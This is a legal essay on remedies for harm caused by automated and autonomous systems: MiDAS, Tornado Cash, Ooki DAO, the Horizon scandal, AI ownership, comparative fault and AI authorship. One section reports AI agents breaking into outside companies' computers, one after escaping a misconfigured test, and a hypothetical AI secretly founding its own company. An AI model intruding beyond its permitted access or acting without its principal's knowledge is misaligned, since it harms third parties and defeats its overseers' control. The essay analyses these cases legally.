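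Claimants had six months to act, and in 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that Bauserman had acted too late because the period ran from the agency's notices. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that it ran from the seizure of the money. Bauserman and Teddy Broe had therefore acted in time, but a third claimant, Karl Williams, had still missed the deadline.

The parties then argued for another three years about whether people could claim damages from the state for breaching its constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that they could, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority began with Hohfeld's idea that a right imposes a duty on someone else, and reasoned that a right with no remedy would be "a hope or a wish". Damages are therefore available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another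 branch already provides an adequate remedy.

The agency argued that people could have appealed against its findings. The majority replied that an administrative appeal couldn't compensate them for the further harm the seizures caused. It added that some people, including Broe, didn't know they had anything to appeal until the deadline had passed. Compensation for further harm matters even to people who got their money back, because if a refund is the only remedy, the state can take a family's money on the basis of software output, keep it for months, and owe nothing for the rent the family couldn't pay in the meantime.

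The majority also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions whether or not they were following an official policy. A claimant who has lost money to an automated system therefore doesn't have to prove that a senior official approved how it worked, or find the employee who configured it.

Justice Viviano, dissenting, accepted that courts may order a government to stop violating the constitution but thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. Such orders would protect people whose money the state hasn't taken yet, but would do much less for Bauserman, who had already lost his money and received it back. Courts in other states have split almost evenly on the question. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts the ruling with a US Supreme Court decision a few weeks earlier that nearly closed off this kind of claim under the federal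 constitution. Someone treated the same way by a federal agency would probably find it harder to win damages.

In 2022, nearly seven years after Bauserman sued, the court assumed the claimants' allegations were true and decided only that their case could proceed. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. No one had seriously disputed that the seizures were the state's, so almost all of the delay came from deadlines and uncertainty about the remedy.

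### Code that nobody can own

Michigan could switch off MiDAS, but some programs can't be switched off because their creators removed that ability. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Its creators can make it immutable, which means nobody can change or delete it while the blockchain lasts.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix cryptocurrency. A user deposits coins into a pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address, which makes it hard to link the withdrawal to the deposit. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use, claiming among other things that a North Korean hacking group had laundered more than $455 million through it. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals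 court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour.

The case depended on the meaning of "property" in the sanctions statute, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that owning something involves being able to exclude others from it. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to update or control the contracts at issue, and anyone with an internet connection could still use them after the sanctions. Because no one could exclude others from the code, no one owned it, and Treasury couldn't block it as property.

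Treasury argued, as a fallback, that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court answered that a contract needs at least two parties and that nobody was behind the code to be the second party. It also regarded the code as a tool that people might use in providing a service, rather than a service itself.

The lower court had ruled for Treasury partly because the organisation behind Tornado Cash stood to profit when people used the contracts. Whether courts look at control or at profit matters a great deal to anyone harmed by such a program, because a developer can escape a test based on control by giving up control of the program and keeping the income. But the Fifth Circuit was interpreting one sanctions statute, so it didn't decide whether a person who releases uncontrollable code might have to compensate its victims. It recognised that its reading left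 a gap in the government's powers and said Congress would have to fill it.

The ruling covered only the immutable contracts, and Treasury could still have sanctioned the hackers or any contracts that somebody controlled. In March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the list altogether. In April the district court held that the original listing had been unlawful and barred Treasury from enforcing it. Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted one, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

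Even after *Van Loon*, people who deposit money in an immutable contract still own it, but they have difficulty enforcing their rights. Suppose the car-loan servicer had instead lent against cryptocurrency and written its default rule into an immutable contract, which sells a borrower's coins whenever a price feed shows that their value has fallen too far. The feed is wrong, and the contract sells every borrower's coins. No one can stop the next sale, even under a court order, so a borrower can't enforce a property rule against the contract. She might still have a claim against the servicer that designed the contract or the company that ran the feed, if that company can be found and was at fault.

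### Who should own a system that has lost its maker?

Ownership is harder to settle when an AI system can move, copy itself and earn money, because somebody could own it and nobody knows who does. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that ordinary property law already contains suitable rules. He is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that agents created by other agents, without human instructions, belong to no one. Fagan's main worry is tax. If an ownerless system prepares tax returns and pays no tax itself, it can undercut businesses that pay tax, and people will have a reason to disown their systems.

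When the maker is traceable, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that the owner of one thing also owns whatever has a prominent connection to it. The owner of a cow owns its calf, for example. He imagines a company, Parent, which builds an AI to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without telling Parent, the AI sets up its own company, Orphan, and sells medical software based on what it has found. (American law generally requires people to be in charge of a company, so he has to assume that this rule has changed.)

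Fagan thinks Parent, which built the system Orphan, should own both Orphan and everything Orphan produces. He leaves aside whether anyone can hold copyright or patents in work with no human author. His closest analogy is with mixed goods, which go to whoever supplied the more valuable ingredient. Orphan did most of the work, but it couldn't have done any of it if Parent hadn't built it. Fagan admits that the philosopher David Hume suggested other tests, including how separate and independent a thing is, and that this one might favour Orphan. He decides by asking which rule gives people better incentives. Parent will invest less in such systems if it can't keep what they earn, and sharing the earnings with Orphan would weaken Parent's incentive for no benefit. Courts could also hold Parent strictly liable for the harm Orphan does, even if Parent couldn't have foreseen it.

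When nobody can trace the maker, Fagan's answer depends mostly on where the system is running.

| Situation | Owner under Fagan's proposal | Intended incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The maker is traceable | The maker, who also owns what the system produces | To invest in useful systems |
| Untraceable, on one firm's private servers | That firm | To control a system it can easily reach |
| Untraceable, on a public cloud | Whoever first gains decrypted access | To capture the system quickly, use it and pay its taxes |
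| Harmful or not worth capturing | Whoever captures or destroys it, who also collects a bounty | To remove it |

For lost systems in the cloud, Fagan would apply the rule of first possession, under which a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. He wouldn't give the system to the cloud company, which did nothing to attract it and has no particular reason to improve it. He also wouldn't automatically give it to the government, which wouldn't control the system until somebody caught it and whose claim would discourage others from trying. Legislators would have to add an exception to anti-hacking laws, which currently bar people from breaking into lost systems.

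The rule of first possession works best when a system has earned its own money and harmed nobody. A finder's claim does not defeat the true owner's, a principle that goes back at least to an English case of 1722 about a chimney sweep's boy who found a jewel. If the car-loan optimiser kept running after its servicer had ceased to exist, and held the proceeds of 200,000 wrongful sales, whoever took control of it shouldn't keep money that the borrowers can trace to their own cars.

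Victims who can't trace their money are in a weaker position, and what they recover depends on whether the finder takes on the system's debts. Suppose an ownerless system holds $10 million and has done $15 million of harm, and breaking into it costs $1 million. A finder who inherits the debts would lose $6 million, so nobody would try. If the finder takes the system free of debts, they make $9 million and the victims get nothing. Fagan wants an owner who can bear the liabilities, but doesn't explain why anyone would volunteer to take on old ones. Maritime law offers a possible compromise, since it pays salvors a reward out of what they save. With a 20% reward, the finder would receive $2 million and make $1 million after costs, leaving $8 million for the victims.

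Fagan also assumes that the risk of losing a system by accident doesn't deter people from building one, because they hardly expect it to happen. In his example, a system worth 100 costs 91 to build. A maker who foresaw a 10% chance of losing it would value it at only 90 and wouldn't build it, but one who ignored the risk would. But a company that runs thousands of agents will know roughly how many go missing. If an agent is worth 100 and is likely to cause 120 in claims, the company is better off losing it and has little reason to label it properly unless the law requires registration.

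A dishonest maker could go further by cutting every visible link to the system and keeping a copy of the decryption key. Fagan's test for first possession is decrypted access, so the maker would be able to possess the system before anyone else. If finders take free of debts, he would get his own system back without its liabilities. A salvage reward would make this much less attractive, because he could recover only a fifth of the money by "finding" it. He could still use the key to move the money out secretly without claiming to have found anything.

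## Why people who are harmed often cannot prove or afford a claim

If the maker of an automated system hides every connection to it, the people it harms have nobody to sue. Most claimants can find someone to sue, but they may still have to prove how the system went wrong from records the other side holds, and pay lawyers more than they lost.

### Suing an organisation with no address

From 2019 to August 2021, the company bZeroX ran a trading platform on the Ethereum blockchain, where people could borrow to bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies. It then handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on decisions using digital tokens. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. The platform worked as before and kept collecting fees, but no company ran it any more.

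The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. It alleged that the founders had expected the change to a DAO to put the platform beyond the reach of regulators. A lawsuit can't proceed until the defendant has received the papers, and according to the law firm Proskauer, the CFTC could not find a physical address or a publicly identifiable person to give them to. So it submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the online forum. The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* reports that Judge William Orrick accepted this as effective service. He confirmed his decision that December after four outside groups objected.

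The judge also held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, and therefore a "person" that the CFTC could sue under the statute. Its token holders controlled the keys that could update the code, pause trading and move funds. Tornado Cash's organisers, by contrast, had permanently removed those powers from the contracts that the Fifth Circuit considered.

Nobody from Ooki appeared in court, which Judge Orrick called a "strategic decision". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he imposed penalties of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also banned further violations and ordered the website removed, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective. The order didn't require anyone to shut down the underlying blockchain protocol, as Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO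 with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem* notes. The founders of the old company had settled separately for $250,000, according to Blockworks.

So a court can find someone to hold liable even where the founders allegedly tried to prevent it. But the CFTC had advantages that a car-loan borrower would lack. Its statute lets it serve papers anywhere in the country, so it only had to show that Ooki had dealings with the United States as a whole. A private claimant usually has to show a connection with the state where she sues. The CFTC also had staff to collect evidence, such as proof that a founder had advertised the platform on Twitter while in the country. Because Ooki defaulted, the judge took the CFTC's factual allegations as true.

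The penalty also went to the government, not to anyone who had lost money on the platform. Users who had lost money in a theft brought their own lawsuit, *Sarcuni v bZx DAO*, and in 2023 another federal judge in California let them argue that the token holders were partners. This argument is powerful because partners are personally liable for each other's business debts, but it only helps a claimant who can identify a token holder.

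### Proving that the computer was wrong

Britain's subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, always knew whom to blame. From 1999 their branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that they make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them itself. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, while Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports more than 700 convictions of branch managers.

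English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults hadn't affected its output. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Chakrabarti argues that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases. But under the old rule, a prosecutor might have to vouch for every till and telephone record in a case, including those that nobody doubted.

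It is hard to know how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The assumption behind it may have been influential anyway. If a court assumes a system works, the defendant has to explain what went wrong inside software she can't inspect.

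The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He represented himself and lost. In 2007 the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

A court that trusts a computer because it is usually right can also make a statistical mistake. Suppose a loan servicer has two million borrowers, 10,000 of whom have defaulted. Its system flags all 10,000, but it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, or 9,950 people. The system is right about 99.5% of accounts, yet about half of the borrowers it flags have not defaulted. A borrower in court needs to know how many of the flags are wrong, but the servicer will prefer to cite the system's overall accuracy.

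Subpostmasters did much better when they sued together. A group of 555, led by Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He said the original version was not remotely robust, and compared the Post Office's defence of the system to insisting that the earth is flat. The group could afford an expert, obtain Fujitsu's internal records of errors, and compare many branches, while Castleton had only known about his own. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the group, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

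The judgment helped people whom the criminal courts had convicted years earlier. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's reliability. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

A public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" towards compensation, The Independent reports. He recommended that ministers define "full and fair" redress as what a civil court would award, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post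 Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025).

He has not yet published the rest, and said in July 2026 that it was still some months away. Rowe reports that the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. They don't expect to have their files ready for prosecutors until late 2027 or early 2028, more than a quarter of a century after the first prosecutions.

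By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of the claims they had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Evidence is still a problem, because someone who used her own savings to cover a false shortfall twenty years ago may not have kept the receipts. The department is setting up an independent review for postmasters who were told they had too little evidence to receive a fixed payment, according to the same announcement. In another review, people who accepted £75,000 and now believe their claims were worth more are asked for a short written explanation, Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*.

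Reform of the presumption has been slower. The government took evidence on it from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it. Her new version in March would have abolished the presumption and required court rules giving people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. According to Hansard, Lord Keen complained for the opposition in that debate that ministers had had long enough to look at the problem, and another speaker regretted that the presumption was still in place. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

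The March version seems better than simply restoring section 69, because it directs effort to the evidence that people dispute. But it would help a defendant only if she could see the supplier's error records, and Horizon's victims mostly couldn't see them.

American courts don't apply the English presumption, but they generally admit a company's routine records unless the other side gives a reason to distrust them. If a borrower sues her loan servicer, its default flag would therefore probably count as evidence against her, and she would need bank statements or similar records to rebut it.

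### Whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks in?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had breached three companies since April and that a Meta model had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for it, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. These admissions largely settle whose systems did it, so a lawsuit would depend mostly on what the laboratories intended and how careful they were.

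The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity. It requires proof of intent, and according to several law firms, no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. The Perplexity ruling doesn't help much, because people had asked the agents in that case to use Amazon for them.

A laboratory that tells an agent to break into a practice target intends an intrusion, but not one into a stranger's computer. If the agent gets out and breaks into one, a court deciding whether the laboratory intended that could look at what the people who set up the test had in mind, as the Singapore judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. It would probably find that they meant the agent to stay inside the test environment. The court could also ask whether they knew that the agent was practically certain to get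 out. Courts often treat such knowledge as intent, but it would be hard to prove for a laboratory's first escape. Finally, the court could treat the agent's own planning as intent and attribute it to the company, but no existing rule clearly allows this.

A negligence claim avoids these difficulties, and each breach that a laboratory discloses makes the next one easier to foresee. But claimants still need expensive experts to show how much security was reasonable. California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI, but they can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility. Meta could make the second argument by pointing to Irregular's mistake.

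Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he doesn't plan to sue OpenAI, even though his company might seem to have a strong claim. He also told CBS in August that he feared attacks by AI agents whose creators are not accountable. A company in this position may reasonably hold back because a lawsuit can take years, exposes its own security to scrutiny, and may damage relations with a business partner. It also has little reason to publicise its weaknesses, because customers whose data an agent exposed might sue it for failing to protect that data. Those customers have claims of their own, but the two companies are likely to hold most of the evidence about the intrusion.

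### When the machine's share of the blame moves to the victim

In many negligence cases, the jury must assign each of several people a percentage of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied OpenClaw, tested what happens to the fault that jurors want to assign to an AI system. In their preregistered experiment, 199 Americans recruited online served as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data.

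The participants divided the fault three times. In the first phase, they could assign it to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI system itself. In the second, they learned that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, so they divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money, and a calculator showed them who would pay what as they changed their answers.

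Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. Nearly 40% of answers assigned the system some fault in the cases about deleted data and a leaked manuscript, compared with 10% to 16% in the cases about a weight-loss plan and a fake kidnapping.

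The researchers measured blame leakage by how much of the system's share of the blame had moved to the victim or the user in the second phase. Three participants happened to give identical answers about the leaked manuscript at first, but their later answers differed.

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
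| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A assigned the system's whole share of the fault to the company that deployed it, so none of that share went to the victim or the user. Participant B divided it among all three in proportion to the fault they already had. Participant C gave the victim and the user more than their proportional shares and even reduced the deployer's share.

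Whether B's answer counts as leakage depends on who should take over the machine's share of the blame. If the deployer should take all of it, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI showed leakage (73%). If proportional sharing is acceptable, only answers like C's count, which is 26 of 95 (27%). The second total excludes two participants who had given the AI all of the blame, because there were no other shares to scale up. The victim's share grew in 40 answers on the first measure and 13 on the second, so leaked blame went to the user more often than to the victim.

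American law has precedents for both measures. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two shares together. But when a defendant can't pay, courts and statutes usually spread the missing share in proportion. The comparison with an employee seems closer when a company put the system to work, because the company chose it, profits from it and can change it. The comparison seems less convincing when a user deliberately misused the system, so the true extent of the problem probably lies between the two figures.

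The participants' answers have large consequences for the victim. If the harm is $100,000, a court applying comparative negligence, the usual American approach, deducts the victim's own share of fault from that amount. Each defendant may then owe only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim may instead collect everything she is owed from either defendant.

| Jury's answer | Both defendants can pay | User can't pay, deployer owes only its share | User can't pay, deployer owes everything |
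|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Participant B | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Participant C | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the user had no money, a victim with C as her juror could therefore collect $25,000 less than one with A. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. If jurors there raised a victim's share of the fault from 0% to 2%, she would lose the whole $100,000. Many other states bar recovery only when the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

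Jurors who understood these cliffs might adjust their percentages to avoid them. In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues found that participants rarely moved from one side of a cliff to the other, and those who did gave reasons unrelated to the law or the money. However, they cite a comparison of real verdicts which found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on victims in states where this bars recovery, though those states may differ in other ways. Based on their results, they suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care.

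It isn't clear how much of the shift in fault came from ruling out the AI system. No group of participants divided the fault twice with the system still included, so some might have changed their answers anyway. The participants also decided alone, without lawyers to argue over the percentages. A real verdict form wouldn't list the system, so nobody can directly observe how much blame real jurors would have given it.

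A borrower can sometimes claim that the servicer had no right to take her car, in which case her own carelessness usually doesn't matter. If she has to claim negligence instead, the servicer can reply that she ignored a letter or failed to check her account.

### What one claim is worth

Suppose the borrower has a good case. To win, she must identify a defendant, attribute the sale to it, prove that it broke a duty, and prove that this caused her loss. If she has an 80% chance at each step after succeeding at the earlier ones, her chance of succeeding at all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Since she lost $1,500, her claim is worth about $614 on average, even if the defendant can pay in full. If suing costs her $5,000, she loses far more by going to court than by giving up.

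Better evidence wouldn't change this, because spending $5,000 to recover $1,500 would lose her money even if she were certain to win. At her current odds, her loss would have to exceed about $12,200 before a lawsuit made financial sense.

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, while in England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, at least in larger cases. The English rule helps people with small claims only if they are very likely to win. If each side spends $5,000 and the loser pays for both, the borrower gains $1,500 by winning and loses $10,000 by losing, so she needs about an 87% chance of winning to break even. With a 41% chance, she would lose about $5,300 on average, compared with about $4,400 if each side paid its own lawyers.

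Small-claims courts reduce the cost of suing and work well for simple disputes like Moffatt's with Air Canada. They are less help to a borrower who has to find out why a model flagged her loan, because small-claims procedure rarely allows an extensive search of the other side's records.

The servicer can make the same calculation. If one borrower in a hundred sued separately, about 820 of the 2,000 would win, and the servicer would pay roughly $1.2 million in damages, or 0.4% of the $300 million that borrowers lost in total. A company that expects to pay such a small share of the losses it causes has little financial reason to check its default flags.

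### What group actions solve, and what blocks them

In a group action, many people bring their claims together and share the cost of proving what they have in common. If investigating the servicer's system costs $5 million, each of the 200,000 borrowers bears $25 of it. Her claim is still worth $614 on average, so the lawsuit is now worthwhile. In an American class action, one person can usually sue on behalf of everyone affected who doesn't opt out, so most of the borrowers wouldn't have to do anything until it was time to claim their money.

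Automation can make a group action easier to bring. If one optimiser misjudges 200,000 loans because of one bad cut-off, the borrowers can all point to that cut-off, whereas they would have to prove 500 different mistakes if 500 clerks had each misjudged 400 loans. A group can also find errors that no member could see alone, as the subpostmasters did when they compared branches.

Critics of group actions argue that a defendant may settle even a weak claim to avoid the risk of a very large loss. Here, all the borrowers win or lose together, so the servicer faces a 41% chance of owing $300 million in a single judgment. Critics also argue that the claimants' lawyers may accept an offer that pays them well but gives their clients little.

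The Horizon case shows how much of a settlement can disappear. The Post Office agreed to pay the 555 claimants £57.75 million in 2019, or about £104,000 each. Legal costs and the investors who had financed the lawsuit took most of it, which left about £12 million, or less than £22,000 each. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, makes a similar complaint about how much costs and funders took from the victims. But without outside money there would probably have been no trial, and the trial led to most of the compensation that followed. (Robodebt's victims also needed a class action.)

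Many American borrowers can't join a class action because their contracts require them to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. The US Supreme Court largely upheld such clauses in *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Almost nobody would go to arbitration over $30. A lender can put the same clause in a car loan, and the borrower usually agrees to it long before she has reason to think about an optimiser.

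Without such a clause, a judge must still find the claims similar enough to try together. This is harder to show if the system treats each person differently. A servicer whose model weighs hundreds of facts about every borrower can argue that the court must examine 200,000 accounts separately. The borrowers might answer that they are challenging something the servicer did to all of them, such as selling cars without a proper check, and that the amounts can be decided later. Chatbots make similarity even harder to show, because a company that once printed one misleading leaflet may now give every customer slightly different bad advice.

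When a group sues together, some members may not have suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked 8,185 members of the group as possible matches. The US Supreme Court allowed damages for only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses during the relevant period. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the majority held that this alone was not a concrete injury.

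English law is more restrictive in most fields. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent, because damages would have required evidence of what had happened to each user. The subpostmasters avoided this problem by joining their lawsuit individually, but that is much less practical for four million people than for 555.

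Courts could in principle use statistics in place of individual evidence. Suppose a careful reviewer would have stopped 40% of the servicer's sales, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that any one borrower lost her car because of the missing review is then 40%, and civil courts normally require more than 50%. All 200,000 borrowers would therefore lose if they sued separately, even though the missing review cost them $120 million in total. A court could order the servicer to pay that sum in equal shares of $600. Judges are often reluctant to do this, partly because 120,000 of the people paid would be borrowers whose cars the servicer would have sold anyway.

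## When the harmed party has also left its decisions to a system

The borrowers who sue the car-loan servicer owned their cars and suffered the loss themselves. Many future claimants will also have software acting for them. Such a claimant may have to show that the right, reliance or loss behind her claim belongs to her or another legal person, and not just to her system.

### Disowning a system and then enforcing its deals

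Suppose the servicer's system has agreed to sell 1,000 repossessed cars to a dealer for $8,000 each. Used-car prices fall to $7,000 and the dealer refuses to buy them, which costs the servicer $1 million. But the servicer has been telling borrowers that it didn't decide on the system's sales. The dealer argues that, if so, he never had a contract with the servicer.

He would probably lose, because a company that makes contracts through software is normally a party to them. The servicer's two positions may also be compatible, since it can accept that the system's acts are legally its own and still deny that it was careless. It contradicts itself only if it denies that the acts were its own, as Air Canada came close to doing over its chatbot. B2C2, the trading firm in the Singapore case, avoided this contradiction because it treated its program's trades as its own from the beginning.

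If the system exceeded its authority, the servicer might not be bound at first, but it could adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The deal then takes effect as if the system had been authorized all along. To ratify, the servicer has to know the important facts and accept the whole transaction, so it can't keep the dealer's promise to pay and reject its own promise that the cars will run.

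That rule applies to one transaction at a time, so a firm can still choose which ones to ratify. Suppose a system makes 100 unauthorised deals, of which 60 turn out to gain the firm $1,000 each and 40 to lose it $1,000 each. The firm gains $20,000 if it is bound by all of them, but $60,000 if it ratifies only the ones that gain it money. In the second case, 40 other businesses lose profitable deals they thought they had made.

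Courts limit this mainly by restricting when a firm can ratify. In the United States, a firm generally can't ratify after the other side has withdrawn, or after circumstances have changed so much that ratification would be unfair. English law has favoured the firm more. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), the Court of Appeal held a man to an offer he had withdrawn before the company approved its director's unauthorised acceptance. Treating software as its user's instrument would largely remove the problem, because the user would be bound at once and have nothing left to ratify.

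Estoppel stops a party from going back on a position when that would be unfair to someone who relied on it. If the dealer hired trucks to collect the cars because the servicer assured him that its system had authority, the servicer can't easily deny that authority later. Under judicial estoppel, American courts can also stop a party that won one case with an argument from arguing the opposite in another.

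Neither kind of estoppel applies very broadly. The borrower can't use the servicer's assurance to the dealer, because the servicer didn't make it to her and she didn't rely on it. Judicial estoppel usually applies only if the first court accepted the argument. Air Canada lost, so judicial estoppel probably wouldn't have stopped it from enforcing a sale its chatbot made the next day.

Claimants may have trouble with reliance too. Moffatt won because Moffatt had read the chatbot's answer and relied on it. Suppose an AI assistant had read the answer instead and bought the tickets without passing it on. A court could treat the assistant's reliance as Moffatt's, as it probably would with a human secretary, or it could decide that the airline had misled nobody. The second ruling would let companies deceive software without consequence. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 addressed a similar doubt in criminal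 law by providing that a person can make a false representation to a machine. That doesn't settle who relied on the representation in a civil claim, and a claimant would still need records showing that her assistant read the false statement and acted on it.

### Work that has no author

A claimant in a copyright or patent dispute may have no right to enforce. The leading American case concerns a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his "Creativity Machine" had produced autonomously. He applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the author must be a human being in the first instance.

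The judges based this on the Copyright Act as a whole. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, which makes little sense if the author can't own property. The Act also refers to an author's death, heirs, nationality, signature and intentions. The judges did not treat any one of these as essential, noting that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights.

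Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee. An employer can be "considered the author" of its employees' work and so own it, but the D.C. Circuit held that a human has to create the work first. His most promising argument was that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The court didn't consider it because he had given it up at the Copyright Office, where he had insisted that the work lacked traditional human authorship.

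The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). This leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean that the justices agreed with it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that they could still take up human authorship in a later case. The Court had earlier declined to review the patent case *Thaler v. Vidal*, in which another appeals court refused to accept an AI system as an inventor. Both applications named the AI alone, so how much a human has to contribute is still undecided, according to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*.

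Most people who use AI are in this unsettled middle ground. The National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT* explains the Copyright Office's view, which is that people can protect what they themselves add, such as their selection and arrangement of material, but that prompts alone are unlikely to make them authors of the output. For one graphic novel, the Office accepted the human's text and her arrangement of text and images but excluded the individual images, which she had generated with Midjourney. Jason Allen is challenging the Office's approach in court. Both sides had asked for judgment without a trial but had no decision by late November, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

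Indian law treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. India's Copyright Office let Thaler amend his application to name himself, but he declined, as The Indian Express' *AI can create a work, but can it be its author?* reports. The Office then refused the application on 31 August 2026, although it found the picture original. The registrar reasoned that the system had worked within an architecture that Thaler had configured, and that "[a]utonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", according to The Indian Express' *AI can create original work but can’t be its author*. A borrower could use the same reasoning against a loan servicer that blames its optimiser.

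Thaler told the Indian office that he wanted the register to show accurately how the picture was made. His experience gives other applicants a reason not to disclose the machine's contribution. Concealing it is risky, because a knowingly false statement can undermine a registration, and naming the wrong inventor can invalidate a patent. But someone who wants to copy the work has to find out how it was made, and the best evidence is usually on the owner's computers.

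A copyright owner's own statements can weaken its claim. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, then sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies. The head of Claude Code had written that "[p]retty much 100% of our code" was written by Claude Code, running on one of the company's models. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* (2026) argues that such boasts are unwise while the Copyright Office holds its present view of AI-written work, but adds that nobody outside the company knows whether AI wrote all of the leaked code. People may also have contributed enough to the program's design to own part of it.

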